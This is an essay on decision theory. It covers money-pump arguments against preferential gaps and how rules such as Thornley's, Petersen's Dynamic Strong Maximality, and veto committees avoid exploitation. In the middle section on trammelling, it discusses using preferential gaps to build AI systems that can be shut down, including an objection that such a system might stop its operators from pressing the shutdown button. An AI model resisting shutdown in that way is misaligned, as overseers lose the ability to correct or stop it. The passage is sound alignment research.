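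In the upfront pump, the candidate could reach a later offer only by making a mistake, but here the owner may refuse the second offer without being irrational. One might therefore worry again whether she can trust herself after an irrational choice.

Gustafsson shows that she need not. Suppose she could reach the fourth offer without any irrational choice. She would still be rational there and might choose either option, so refusing the third offer was irrational after all. Suppose instead that she could rationally reach the third offer but not the fourth. She would accept the third, so at the second offer she might have gone either way, and she should have accepted the first out of caution. Finally, suppose she could rationally reach the second offer but not the third. Then she would have to pay two dollars at the second offer, and paying one dollar at the start would be better. In every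 case, refusing the first offer is irrational.

### What the argument assumes

Most of the assumptions behind the case against cycles carry over. The argument about gaps needs these further premises:

- If a gap survives a small loss on one option, it also survives some small loss on the other. Gustafsson thinks that whatever makes the comparison perplexing should work in both directions.
- If an agent with rational beliefs and preferences makes an irrational sequence of choices, at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
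- Whether a choice is rational now does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.
- If an agent can take an option now or move on to a choice between a soured version of it and something else, it is irrational to move on and then take the soured version.

Separability, the principle that only what the agent can still reach matters, also returns with a larger part to play.

The pump works only if the owner still has no preference between the egg and the album when either one comes with a small loss. If she preferred the egg to the album minus a dollar, she would keep the egg at the fourth offer. She could then refuse the third offer without risk, and she would have no reason to pay at the first. The condition may fail for a person who cannot compare existing with never existing, since it is hard to see how never existing could come with a small loss. Gustafsson sets this case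 aside by restricting the theory to outcomes that could result from some decision the agent might face.

The last premise in the list goes further than his central one, which concerns only what an agent could have kept by walking away. The owner could not have kept the album that way. She takes it at the third offer to avoid paying a dollar for it at the fourth, and that loss would have left the dealer without the album. Gustafsson regards similar losses as less clearly irrational in the case of the three envelopes. The premise is at least narrow, since it covers only a choice followed by one more, so it does not apply to the endless series of trades in which every agent has to forgo some gain.

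### Why separability matters most

Gustafsson uses separability twice. In Chang's pump, he uses it to argue that the owner's second choice is not irrational, so the first must be, which supports the rule of caution. In his own pump, he uses it to argue that both options are still rationally permissible at the fourth offer, even though the owner has just turned down the same album for free.

Suppose she gave up the principle only at the fourth offer, where she refused to pay a dollar for an album she could have had for nothing a moment earlier, and so kept the egg. At the third offer, she might then accept and end up with the album or refuse and end up with the egg, since she prefers neither. At the second offer, she would refuse to pay two dollars for the egg, because she could otherwise keep it for free or exchange it for an album she likes at least as much as the egg minus two dollars.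 She would refuse to pay a dollar at the start for the same reason, so the dealer would get nothing.

The dean's candidate also escapes the upfront pump if he rejects separability, but to keep the full professorship without paying, he must turn down the assistant professorship at the last offer, although he prefers it. The owner can refuse all four offers without going against her preferences, because she prefers the egg to what the first two would give her and has no preference at the last two.

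Separability has a good deal in its favour. Bradley's *Pick the sugar* reports an argument by Adam Elga that what an agent is rationally required to do, given its options and preferences, should not depend on how it came to face those options. This is persuasive when the agent prefers one of the options, since the past would then have to override that preference. It is less persuasive when there is a gap in the agent's preferences, because the past would only settle a choice that those preferences leave open.

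Bradley discusses a puzzle from Brian Hedden in which the same conflict arises without a dealer. One box holds tickets for a safari and another holds tickets for a scuba-diving holiday. You prefer neither holiday to the other, and adding $50 to either would not change that. On Monday you must put $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday you take one box. If you put the money with the safari tickets and then take the scuba holiday, you miss out on $50 that you could have had by putting it with the scuba tickets. But on Tuesday you are choosing between the safari with $50 and the scuba holiday without it, and you prefer neither.

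The rule of caution doesn't prevent this because the same thing may happen whichever box gets the money. Peter Hammond described a money pump with the same structure, in which either first choice leads to a point where the agent may pay for something it could have had for free. Gustafsson does not consider it a plausible way to exploit anyone, since the trader may merely swap one good for the other.

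In Bradley's analysis, three plausible claims about the boxes cannot all be true:

- Preferences may have gaps.
- You may choose an option if you prefer nothing else on offer to it.
- You may not take the box without the money on Tuesday.

Elga and Martin Peterson reject preference gaps, while Hedden seems inclined to allow you to take the box without the money. Bradley rejects the second claim, that a choice is permissible whenever you prefer no other available option. He agrees that you should never choose an option when you prefer another available one. But when you have no preference between two options, he thinks something else may favour one of them, such as what you chose earlier.

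Gustafsson comes close to this view. He thinks that when there is a gap between two options, choosing either is not irrational, but he denies that rationality positively permits either choice. He still maintains that nothing in the past can make either choice irrational. If he is wrong about that, an agent can have gaps and refuse every offer in his pump, and his arguments for the remaining axioms can no longer rely on completeness.

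### Can a finite mind rank everything?

Completeness may also seem to demand too much of any real agent, since nobody could form an opinion about every pair of options. Gustafsson uses his comparison with a calculator to reply that the agent needs only a procedure for ranking two options when it compares them. He notes that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern expected utility theory, likewise required only that a person can say which of two alternatives she prefers when asked.

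This is a good answer to the worry about storage, but running the procedure may still take too much computation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a result by Camara that agents can efficiently compute choices that satisfy the axioms for some simple utility functions, but not for a large class of others. Agents with the harder functions must either settle for approximately maximising them or satisfy the axioms and give up on even coming close to the best result by their original standard. A procedure may also finish without producing a ranking. The owner of the egg may have compared it with the album as carefully as anyone could and still rank neither at least as high as the other. Gustafsson's reply about calculators doesn't show that the egg's owner has made a mistake, so in her case the argument for completeness depends on the pump.

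## May an agent let past options guide its present choice?

Gustafsson's pump against the owner of the egg works only if, at the fourth offer, she can pay a dollar for an album she has just declined to take for free. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a rule that prevents this, under which an agent never chooses anything it ranks strictly below an option it has already turned down. He argues that artificial agents with preferential gaps would have good reasons to follow the rule, though he does not claim that rationality requires it. He concludes that money pumps give us little reason to predict that such agents will have complete preferences.

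In Chang's pump, the owner may still swap her egg for the album, because she does not prefer the egg. The dealer then offers her the egg back for the album and a dollar. If she accepted, she would end with A−, the egg less a dollar, which she ranks below the egg she turned down. Under the rule, she therefore keeps the album. This goes against none of her preferences, since she has none between the album and A−. The rule also protects her from Gustafsson's longer pump. Once she has refused the free album, she may not pay for it, so she can refuse all four offers and keep her egg.

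Hedden's puzzle about the two boxes has the same solution. If you put the $50 with the safari tickets on Monday, you turn down the chance of a scuba holiday with $50. On Tuesday you are not permitted to take the scuba holiday without the money, so you go on safari.

Thornley proves that his rule never makes an agent act against a strict preference. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it uses backward induction. If an agent lacks the knowledge or the foresight, he says, we can blame its losses on that and not on its preferences. Suppose the agent can take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z:

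1. The agent foresees the later choice, so it goes on only if at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X.
2. Suppose the rule then made it act against a strict preference. The rule would have to exclude one option, say Y, for being worse than X, while the agent preferred Y to Z.
3. Z is worse than Y and Y is worse than X, so by transitivity Z is worse than X.
4. Both options are then worse than X, which contradicts the first step.

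Thornley says the proof extends easily to more outcomes. In a longer series, though, the agent has to plan with the rule in mind. Suppose the owner passes up the egg, then the album, and must then choose between the egg less a dollar and the album less a dollar. Each is worse than something she turned down, so the rule leaves her nothing to choose. Yet when she passed up the album, she could still have got the egg less a dollar, which she does not rank below the album. She avoids this situation only if she sees, while she can still take the album, that the rule will exclude both later options.

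An agent can make sure she never ends up with something worse than an option she passed up if she picks a target outcome at the outset and prefers no other available outcome to it. At least one such outcome exists when the possible outcomes are finite in number and her strict preferences are transitive.

The closely related Caprice Rule also applies to the whole series of choices. An agent with gaps in its preferences may choose as it likes, provided that at least one way of filling the gaps is consistent with all its choices together. Rabinowicz's owner, who was undecided between two complete rankings, may act on either, but she must use the same one for both trades.

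### Choosing among whole plans

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops Dynamic Strong Maximality, a rule for choosing among plans. It builds on Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices proposed by the decision theorist Richard Bradley. An agent following Strong Maximality first rules out every option that is worse than another on offer. It then rules out any option it ranks equally with one already ruled out, and repeats this step until it can rule out no more.

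Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and B, but has a preferential gap between A+ and B. It rules out A because A+ is better, and then B because B is no better than A, which leaves A+. These preferences are not transitive, but Petersen requires only that the agent never rank each option in a series at least as high as the next while strictly preferring the last to the first.

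When choices follow one another, the agent compares the plans it can still carry out. It may follow a plan if the plan meets two conditions:

- Strong Maximality allows the plan among those still available.
- No other plan that meets the first condition was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

At the start of Chang's pump, the owner can plan to end up with the egg, the album, or the egg less a dollar. She rules out the third because keeping the egg without paying is better. By the second offer she no longer has the egg, and both remaining plans meet the first condition. She keeps the album because that plan was acceptable at the start and the plan to pay was not. The second condition applies only to plans that meet the first, so it never makes her act against a preference.

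Petersen's rule also deals with forgone gains. Suppose the dealer will first offer the album for the egg, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album. If the owner refuses the first offer, she keeps the egg when she could have had the egg plus a dollar. Thornley's rule allows her to refuse because she has not turned anything down before. Petersen's rule makes her reject the plan of keeping the egg from the start. She must therefore trade it for the album, even though she does not prefer the album, and may then either keep the album or trade it for the egg plus a dollar.

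Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no money pump can force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences allow either. He proves that when outcomes are certain, an agent that meets his condition on preferences and uses Strong Maximality is unexploitable even if it never looks ahead.

This is consistent with Gustafsson's pump, which forces the owner to pay because she looks ahead and is cautious about what she might do later. A short-sighted owner compares the egg less a dollar with the free egg in front of her and refuses to pay. She refuses to pay two dollars for the same reason. But she may then refuse the free album and later pay a dollar for it, so she is not opportunistic.

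Dynamic Strong Maximality removes this vulnerability. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule will still find an acceptable plan acceptable while carrying it out, and will never accept a continuation it would have rejected earlier. Under certainty, the agent can therefore reach exactly the outcomes that Strong Maximality would allow in a direct choice at the start. This holds even if the agent plans without considering whether it will stick to its plan.

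The result extends to chance events if the agent's preferences stay the same and the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. An agent that uses backward induction with Petersen's rule does not need the second condition. It remains opportunistic even if somebody predicts its later choice and acts on the prediction. Backward induction with Strong Maximality alone is not enough, because the agent then compares only the options left at each point.

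### Does the rule fill in the gaps?

An agent might follow Petersen's rule, lose nothing, and end up behaving exactly as if it had complete preferences. Petersen calls this worry trammelling. The worry matters to him because Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to design AI systems that people can shut down. Thornley hopes that a system with no preference between early and late shutdown would have no reason to spend resources on pressing the shutdown button or protecting it. The design would fail if following the rule made the system act as if it had no such gaps.

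Petersen and his co-author Eric Chen first consider an agent that knows the whole series of choices. They distinguish between the options an agent's preferences permit, the options its preferences require, and the option it happens to take. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop. It still does not prefer the hay, since it could just as well have walked towards the water.

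Once the owner has traded her egg for the album, she must turn down the dealer's offer of the egg less a dollar, even though she has no preference between that and the album. Petersen does not count this as filling a gap in her preferences, because the owner chose among three plans at the start and ruled out the one that ends with the egg less a dollar, which is worse than keeping the egg.

This argument does not cover choices that the agent had not imagined. Petersen proves that if unexpected choices bring no new outcomes, the agent can still pick arbitrarily among the outcomes that were acceptable at the start. If they do bring new outcomes, the agent may not be free to pick arbitrarily. Suppose the owner takes the album over the egg plus a dollar, believing this is her last choice, and the dealer then offers her the plain egg for the album. She has no preference between the album and the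 egg, but under an extended version of the rule she must refuse, because she knew she could have had the egg plus a dollar.

Petersen also proves that this has a limit. Suppose an agent's options fall into classes, and it can compare any two options in the same class but never two from different classes. One class might contain eggs with various sums of money, another albums with various sums, and a third holidays. The choice then always stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes, such as the best egg, the best album and the best holiday.

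However, few ordinary gaps fit this description. The owner would presumably take the egg plus a million dollars over the album. She can then compare the egg with the egg plus a million, and the egg plus a million with the album, but not the egg with the album. Her options do not fall into separate classes, so the limit does not apply to her. Under a weaker theorem that does apply, she may still choose arbitrarily if she can compare none of the options before her with one another and prefers no other outcome to any of them. The theorem does not establish how often she will face such a choice.

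John Wentworth, who has argued jointly with David Lorell that preferential gaps lead agents into dominated strategies, objected that Petersen had only moved the trammelling to the start. On Wentworth's reading, the agent somehow picks one of the permissible plans at the outset, then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. His objection concerns what the agent actually does, so it applies even if other plans were permissible and nobody could have predicted which one the agent would pick. A system designed this way might settle on a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then stop its operators from pressing it.

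Petersen replied that we can tell which outcomes an agent has no preference among by looking at which ones its preferences permit. An agent whose preferences permit several outcomes does not mind shifting probability from one to another, and Thornley's design relies on this. Petersen agreed that this is not enough to make a system accept shutdown, for which Thornley's proposal requires further conditions.

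He also denied that an agent's choice of a plan reveals a complete ranking. An agent with gaps between all versions of A and all versions of B will choose A+ or B when offered A, A+ and B. A complete ranking that ranks A+ and B equally predicts this correctly. But it also predicts that the agent will certainly choose B+ when offered A+, B and B+, whereas the agent may in fact choose A+.

The example shows that assuming the agent has complete preferences would give wrong predictions across the range of choices it might face. Wentworth's point still holds for a single series of offers that the agent knows from the start. An observer who saw only the choices it made on the way to B could always describe it as an agent that ranks B highest. In that setting, it differs from such an agent only in what it might have done instead.

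### Keeping to a plan

Thornley and Petersen describe policies that an agent can follow without loss. Gustafsson holds that an agent can break these policies without being irrational, because he treats a rejected option as a sunk cost. He therefore rejects resolute choice, in which an agent keeps to a plan it has adopted even when it would otherwise choose differently.

He examines other writers' proposals for being resolute, mostly by applying them to the dean's upfront pump. The candidate there plans to refuse every offer and keep the full professorship, A. At the third offer, he can have the assistant professorship, C, which he prefers. The proposals have to explain what could make him refuse it.

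The candidate might act against his preference for C, but Gustafsson thinks this would be irrational. The descriptions of the contracts are supposed to include everything the candidate cares about, so his preference already takes all of it into account.

McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, argues for resoluteness. He sets out several plausible conditions on choice over time that imply the usual principles of ordering and independence, and points out that these conditions can conflict. When he weakens them to avoid the conflict, the usual foundations no longer hold. *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?* identifies the two premises he questions as separability and the principle that an agent should rank plans exactly as it ranks the prospects they lead to.

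He defends resoluteness partly because an agent that cannot count on its later self has to spend resources to control it, as the candidate does when he pays the dean $20. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, applies the same reasoning to societies. People who treat rules as mere maxims have to secure cooperation through precommitment and threats, which use up scarce resources, limit people's freedom, and still achieve only a second-best result.

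Adrian Piper explains in *McClennen on Resolute Choice* that McClennen requires a plan the agent can defend both when it plans and when it chooses, rather than asking the later self to obey blindly. The agent cares about saving resources at both times. In the same work, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Piper adds that for McClennen the later self has an incentive to keep the earlier resolve when doing so gives the best outcome for the two selves together.

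By this reasoning, the candidate can defend his plan even at the third offer. If he were someone who gave in, he would have paid $20 at the start, and he prefers the free contract to that. Gustafsson grants that this may be a compelling reason to adopt the plan. But at the third offer the alternative to A is C rather than A−, and the candidate prefers C to A. McClennen compares a life with resolutions to a life without them, while Gustafsson compares the two contracts still available.

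Even if losing money for nothing is a sign of irrationality, avoiding the loss may not prove rationality, so the money saved does not by itself settle the matter in McClennen's favour. The candidate also has no good reason to resolve on A in particular. He would rather resolve to take C than A, B than C, and A than B, so whichever plan he adopts, he could have adopted another that he prefers.

He might instead change his preferences and stop wanting C when he adopts the plan. Gustafsson replies that this concedes the money-pump argument's point. If the candidate can save his money only by dropping his cyclic preferences, they still seem irrational. Piper's remedy for cyclical choice invites the same reply, because she would have the agent choose only on its genuine preferences, which she takes to be transitive.

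Another suggestion is that adopting the plan leaves the candidate unable to accept the later offers. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since people can plainly depart from plans they have made. His second objection also applies to changing one's preferences. If the candidate could bind himself or change his mind at the first offer, he would have an extra option that the pump does not include. If we add that option with a high enough cost, the candidate will not take it, and he is left with the choices he had before.

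### Caring about the past

The candidate might also value keeping to his plan. He would then prefer taking the full professorship as planned to breaking his plan and taking the assistant professorship. Some writers describe this as a second-order preference for steadfastness, a level above his ordinary preferences. Gustafsson replies that anything the candidate cares about belongs in his overall preferences, so no second level is needed.

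Gustafsson then asks why the candidate should care at all. Having adopted the plan does not in itself give the candidate a reason to keep to it, and even when he adopted it, he preferred C to A apart from the plan. A special dislike of being pumped gives him no good reason either. In the standard pump, the dean's last offer is A− in exchange for B. By then the candidate cannot have A, so Gustafsson sees no reason for him to care that he once could have.

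In the upfront pump, the candidate's dislike of being pumped might seem to make sense when he hears the first offer, because he has not yet lost anything. Gustafsson answers that once the candidate has refused to pay, nobody can pump him any more. His dislike then gives him no reason to avoid B, so he takes it. Since he can foresee this, he should already regard A as lost.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives a more persuasive reason to let the past count. He defends agents whose preferences among gambles violate independence. If such an agent cares only about what can still happen, it may plan one thing before a gamble and want another partway through. Machina answers that a risk the agent has run remains relevant even if nothing came of it. The risk is gone "in the sense of having been consumed", much as a meal is gone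 once eaten.

In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. Her daughter wins the toss. If the mother considered only the options still open, she would toss again, because she prefers a toss to giving her daughter the treat outright. Instead, she gives her daughter the treat because her son has already had his chance.

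The mother does not act against her present preference, because that preference takes account of the toss. *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* cites Machina for the idea that today's preference is yesterday's preference, updated. It also objects that when an earlier commitment seems to govern a later choice, the cause is a confounding factor, such as an outside commitment or a hidden choice point, rather than the agent's attitude to risk.

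Gustafsson could accommodate the mother by counting a treat won in a fair draw as a different outcome from a treat given without one, because a mother may rationally care about fairness. The dean's candidate has no comparable reason to distinguish outcomes, because the offers he refused haven't changed the contract he has. Machina's defence therefore helps an agent only when the past bears on something the agent may reasonably care about.

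### When the plan only breaks ties

Gustafsson's last form of resolute choice, the Conservative Approach, is much more modest: the agent follows its plan unless it prefers to do otherwise. Thornley's rule and Petersen's second condition work in the same way. An owner who follows this approach never acts against a preference. Her gap does not change, she can still accept any offer, and she need not value her plan for its own sake. Gustafsson's objections to the other forms therefore do not apply to her.

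Gustafsson has to argue that the agent's earlier plan gives her no reason at all to follow it. At the fourth offer in his own pump, she can keep the egg or pay a dollar for the album. When she planned to keep the egg, she did not prefer that plan to one that ended with the album less a dollar. She presumably rejected the second plan only because she could get the album for free, which she no longer can. If she pays, he says, her earlier refusal of the free album looks irrational, but the payment itself does not.

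This may well be right about her reasons at the fourth offer. But she has no stronger reason to pay than to keep the egg, so the plan only needs to settle a choice that her preferences leave open, not outweigh a reason to pay. She could also settle it by flipping a coin, but unlike the plan, that would sometimes lead her to pay for something she could have had for nothing.

Gustafsson allows that an agent may happen to follow the Conservative Approach, which conflicts with separability only if breaking the plan would be irrational. But his argument for caution applies even to an owner who is certain she will keep to her plan, so she would have to pay a dollar to guard against breaking it.

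Someone who accepts all of Gustafsson's premises can reply that this shows what is wrong with having gaps. But it seems at least as reasonable to conclude that an agent who knows her own habits doesn't need to be so cautious. A forecaster can leave the dispute open, since an owner who follows the rule keeps her dollar without giving up her gaps.

A plan that only breaks ties does not constrain the dean's candidate, because he strictly prefers C to A at the third offer. The upfront pump therefore still works on him.

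Thornley's rule would save the candidate's money, but only by making him act against a preference. Once he has turned down B, he may not take C, because he prefers B to C. He has to keep A, although he prefers C to A. Thornley's proof does not apply to him because it assumes transitive strict preferences, and his are not transitive. Petersen's rule gives him no guidance, because he ranks each of A, A−, B and C below one of the others, and so the rule excludes every plan he has.

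One can therefore reject separability where an agent has a preferential gap and keep it where the agent has a preference. This stops the money pump against the owner of the egg, but not the one against the candidate.

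## How does a committee with vetoes avoid being pumped?

Thornley's rule requires the egg's owner to remember what she has turned down, and Petersen's requires her to compare whole plans. An agent can also protect itself without memory or a plan, by keeping what it has unless it prefers the alternative. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth models such an agent as a committee in which every member has a veto. Four years later, he and Lorell argued that preferential gaps lead agents into dominated strategies.

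His example is an agent that prefers pizza with pepperoni, mushroom or both to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings to either one alone. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. An indifferent agent would swap back and forth as long as the swaps were free, so this agent is not indifferent between the two.

Suppose the agent is really a committee of two. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushroom, so we can give them these utilities:

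| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

A member approves any change that doesn't lower its own utility, and the committee makes a change only if both members approve. The committee will therefore accept either topping in place of plain cheese, and both toppings in place of one. But if it has pepperoni and is offered mushroom, the swap would lower the pepperoni member's utility from 1 to 0, so that member vetoes it. The mushroom member likewise vetoes a swap from mushroom to pepperoni.

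Neither member has a gap in its preferences. The committee has one because its members disagree.

### Why the committee never pays for nothing

To pump the committee, a trader would have to lead it back to the pizza it started with, but with less money. Suppose the members share a purse and value what is in it. The proof that no trader can do this is short:

1. The committee accepts a trade only if it lowers no member's utility.
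2. After any number of trades, each member's utility is therefore at least as high as it was at the start.
3. The original pizza with less money in the purse would give every member who values money a lower utility than at the start.
4. So no series of accepted trades can end there.

A committee with vetoes avoids being pumped if at least one member values money, because that member would veto some trade along the way. The proof assumes that the members' utilities stay the same, but not that anyone knows which offers are coming. Thornley's proof needs both that knowledge and backward induction.

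Members who do look ahead are safe too. Suppose they know the whole series of offers and approve an offer only if accepting it would lead to a result at least as good for them as refusing it. If the committee refuses the last offer, it keeps what it holds, so any member whom the offer would make worse off will veto it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier offer, so no member ends the series worse off than they began.

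With the utilities in the table, the committee would not pay even a cent to replace cheese with pepperoni, because the mushroom member would pay and gain nothing. The committee would still be safe if it were more willing to pay. Suppose the utilities are (0, 0) for cheese, (2, 1) for pepperoni, (1, 2) for mushroom and (3, 3) for both toppings, so that each member likes the other's topping a little. The committee will now pay a small sum to replace cheese, but it still won't swap one topping for the other, and the proof works as before.

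The owner of the egg can protect herself in the same way if she chooses like a committee, with one member who ranks the egg well above the album and another who ranks it well below. In Chang's pump, the egg member vetoes the first trade. In the longer pump that Gustafsson designed for cautious owners, she paid a dollar at the start because, if she refused, she might make either of two choices at the fourth offer. The committee would make only one of those choices, because the egg member would veto paying a dollar for the album, so all the members can safely refuse to pay at the start.

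Gustafsson replied that an owner who keeps what she holds merely out of habit could break the habit without being irrational. This is harder to say of the committee, because paying for the album at the fourth offer would require the vote of the egg member, who strictly prefers to keep the egg. Each member can therefore respect separability, considering only the options the committee can still reach and never voting against its own preference. Only the committee as a whole chooses differently between the same two options depending on which one it holds.

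### One line or several

One could try to describe the pizza agent without a committee by sorting the options into a single line. This is always possible if the agent's preferences contain no cycle and there are finitely many options. At least one option is not preferred to any other, so we put it first, remove it from the list, and repeat. An option's utility is its place in the line, counting from zero. For the pizzas, we might get cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both toppings 3.

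Wentworth calls this a "weak" utility function. Whenever the agent prefers one option to another, the preferred option has the higher number, but the agent doesn't always prefer the option with the higher number. The line puts mushroom above pepperoni, but the reverse order would work equally well, because the agent has no preference between them and won't trade either for the other. Someone who read the line as an ordinary utility function would wrongly expect the agent to trade pepperoni for mushroom.

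Knowing more about the committee would not resolve the difficulty, because it has no hidden preference for mushroom to find. It would keep its pepperoni however long we watched. If it did have such a preference, a weak utility function would be a reasonable guess at it, and further observation might confirm the guess.

We can describe the agent correctly by keeping both lines and treating each as a committee member. Both lines put pepperoni above cheese, so both members approve a swap from cheese to pepperoni. They disagree about pepperoni and mushroom, so one member or the other vetoes any swap between those two.

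The same method works for any finite set of options if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and contain no cycle. If the agent does not rank two options, X and Y, we can add a preference for X over Y without creating a cycle, because a cycle would require the agent to rank Y above X already. We can then put all the options in an order that keeps the agent's preferences and places X above Y. By the same reasoning, another order places Y above X. If we do this for every unranked pair and assign each order to a committee member, the members will agree on all of the agent's preferences and on nothing else.

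A committee with vetoes can only represent an agent whose preferences are transitive. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C, no such committee can behave like it, because members who all approve the moves from C to B and from B to A would also approve the move from C to A. Wentworth avoids the problem by counting an agent as preferring A to C whenever a chain of preferences connects them.

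An agent with such preferences behaves as if it had a committee inside it, but a single mind that couldn't compare the two toppings would behave the same way. We therefore can't use this method to tell what is inside the agent. Wentworth suggests that human behaviour may approximate the choices of a committee, which he thinks would help explain why people often describe themselves as having competing parts. He imagines that we might one day check by scanning a brain for several separate optimisers.

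### How many members are needed?

The method above may use far more members than necessary. Mathematicians call the smallest sufficient number the order dimension of the preferences. If an agent can rank every option, its preferences have an order dimension of one, since a single member with an ordinary utility function is enough. The pizza agent's preferences have an order dimension of two.

With a third topping, the agent needs three members. Suppose the toppings are pepperoni, mushroom and olives, and the agent prefers one pizza to another only if it has all of the other's toppings and at least one more. The agent has no preference between olives alone and pepperoni with mushroom. If it has the olive pizza, it won't trade it for the other, so some member must rank olives alone above pepperoni with mushroom. For the same reason, some member must rank pepperoni alone above mushroom with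 olives, and some member must rank mushroom alone above pepperoni with olives.

No member can do two of these jobs. Suppose one member ranked olives alone above pepperoni with mushroom, and also ranked pepperoni alone above mushroom with olives. The committee always accepts an extra topping, so this member must rank pepperoni with mushroom at least as high as pepperoni alone, and mushroom with olives at least as high as olives alone. Putting these together, we get:

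olives > pepperoni and mushroom ≥ pepperoni > mushroom and olives ≥ olives

The member would have to rank olives above olives, which is impossible. The other combinations fail for the same reason, so the agent needs at least three members. Three are enough if each cares about one topping. By the same argument, an agent with a longer menu needs one member for each topping. With infinitely many options, it may need infinitely many members.

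### Why a majority is not enough

One reader of *Why Subagents?* wondered whether the parts of a human mind would need to agree unanimously, since a majority might decide instead. Another reply suggested that some parts may be strong enough to block a given decision, and that those parts alone would resemble a committee with vetoes. The difference matters because a committee that decides by majority can have cyclic preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent.

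Suppose a committee has three members choosing among A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Then two of the three members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox.

The committee now has the same preferences as the dean's candidate, so the dean can pump it with the same three offers. Suppose each member gives its favourite option a utility of 3, its next choice 2 and its last choice 1.

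| Trade | A member | B member | C member | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C for A | −2 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| B for C | +1 | +1 | −2 | 2 |
| A for B and a fee | +1, less the fee | −2, less the fee | +1, less the fee | 2 |
| All three trades | less the fee | less the fee | less the fee | |

Every trade wins a majority, but together the trades leave every member worse off. If the members had vetoes, someone would have blocked each trade, and the committee would still have A and its money.

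The majority committee can be pumped even if it looks ahead. In the upfront pump, it would end up with B if it refused to pay, as the candidate would have. The A member and the C member both prefer A minus a small fee to B, so they vote to pay.

Requiring a larger majority makes a pump harder to build but does not rule it out. Suppose twelve members choose among twelve options arranged in a circle. Each member has a different favourite and ranks the others in order around the circle from there. Eleven members then prefer the first option to the second. The exception is the member whose favourite is the second option, who ranks the first last. The same holds for every option and the next one around the circle, including the twelfth and the first. A trader can therefore lead the committee backwards round the whole circle by votes of eleven to one. Given enough options, any voting rule that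 overrides a lone dissenter, whoever it is, can be pumped in the same way.

A committee can also avoid pumps without vetoes, by adding up its members' utilities and accepting a change whenever the total rises. In the example with three members, A, B and C each have a total of 6, and paying a fee lowers the total, so the committee would not pay to cycle through them. But a committee that adds up utilities has a single utility function and therefore no preferential gaps. Vetoes allow a committee to avoid pumps while keeping its gaps.

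### Economists' committees

Wentworth considers only outcomes that are certain. He conjectures that something similar holds under uncertainty for committees whose members each maximise expected utility, but calls this "a wide-open problem". Economists had already worked out much of the theory of such committees, usually without calling them committees.

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's but without completeness. He looked for a weak utility function extended to lotteries, one that gives the preferred lottery the higher expected utility whenever the agent has a preference. In a correction to the paper, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, as they would for a finite committee of members who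 each maximise expected utility, or if one of his other assumptions is strengthened.

A single function, like the single line, ranks lotteries that the agent does not. In *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok instead use a set of utility functions. The agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as much expected utility as the second. They prove that such a set exists if the agent satisfies the standard axioms other than completeness and the prizes meet a technical condition, which any finite list of prizes does. They also show that the set is unique in a well-defined sense.

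Two committees can have the same preferences over pizzas but different preferences over gambles. Suppose a gamble yields both toppings with probability p and plain cheese otherwise. With the utilities in the first table, the pepperoni member will give up a guaranteed pepperoni pizza for the gamble only if p is 1. With the other utilities, where pepperoni is worth (2, 1) and both toppings (3, 3), the committee will trade pepperoni for the gamble if p is at least 2/3. If it starts with the gamble, it will trade it for pepperoni only if p is at most 1/3. Between 1/3 and 2/3 it keeps whichever it has, so its gap covers a range of probabilities, as in Aumann's cocoa example.

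The proof that nobody can pump the committee still works if we replace utility with expected utility. Bad luck may leave a member worse off, but no series of accepted trades can guarantee it. This doesn't settle Wentworth's conjecture, because Dubra and his co-authors derive the committee by assuming the independence axiom, and he wants to derive it from the fact that nobody can exploit the agent.

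Members may also disagree about what is likely to happen. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, considers agents represented by a committee whose members each have their own probabilities and utilities. Without completeness, the usual axioms guarantee only that at least one member values each prize the same whatever happens. For the others, a prize's value may depend on what happens, as an umbrella's value depends on whether it rains. Nau needs a stronger axiom to ensure that members of the first kind alone can represent the agent.

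### Keeping the status quo

None of these representations specifies what an agent does when its members disagree. Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002, first circulated in 1986) adds an assumption called inertia, under which the agent stays with the status quo unless it prefers the alternative. Bewley also gives the agent many probability distributions instead of one, so that it prefers one gamble to another only if the first has a higher expected value under all of them.

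Suppose the agent's estimates of the chance of rain range from 30% to 50%, and someone offers to trade a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The agent will buy the ticket for less than 30 cents and sell one for more than 50 cents. At any price in between, it does nothing, because the committee member with the lowest estimate vetoes buying and the member with the highest vetoes selling.

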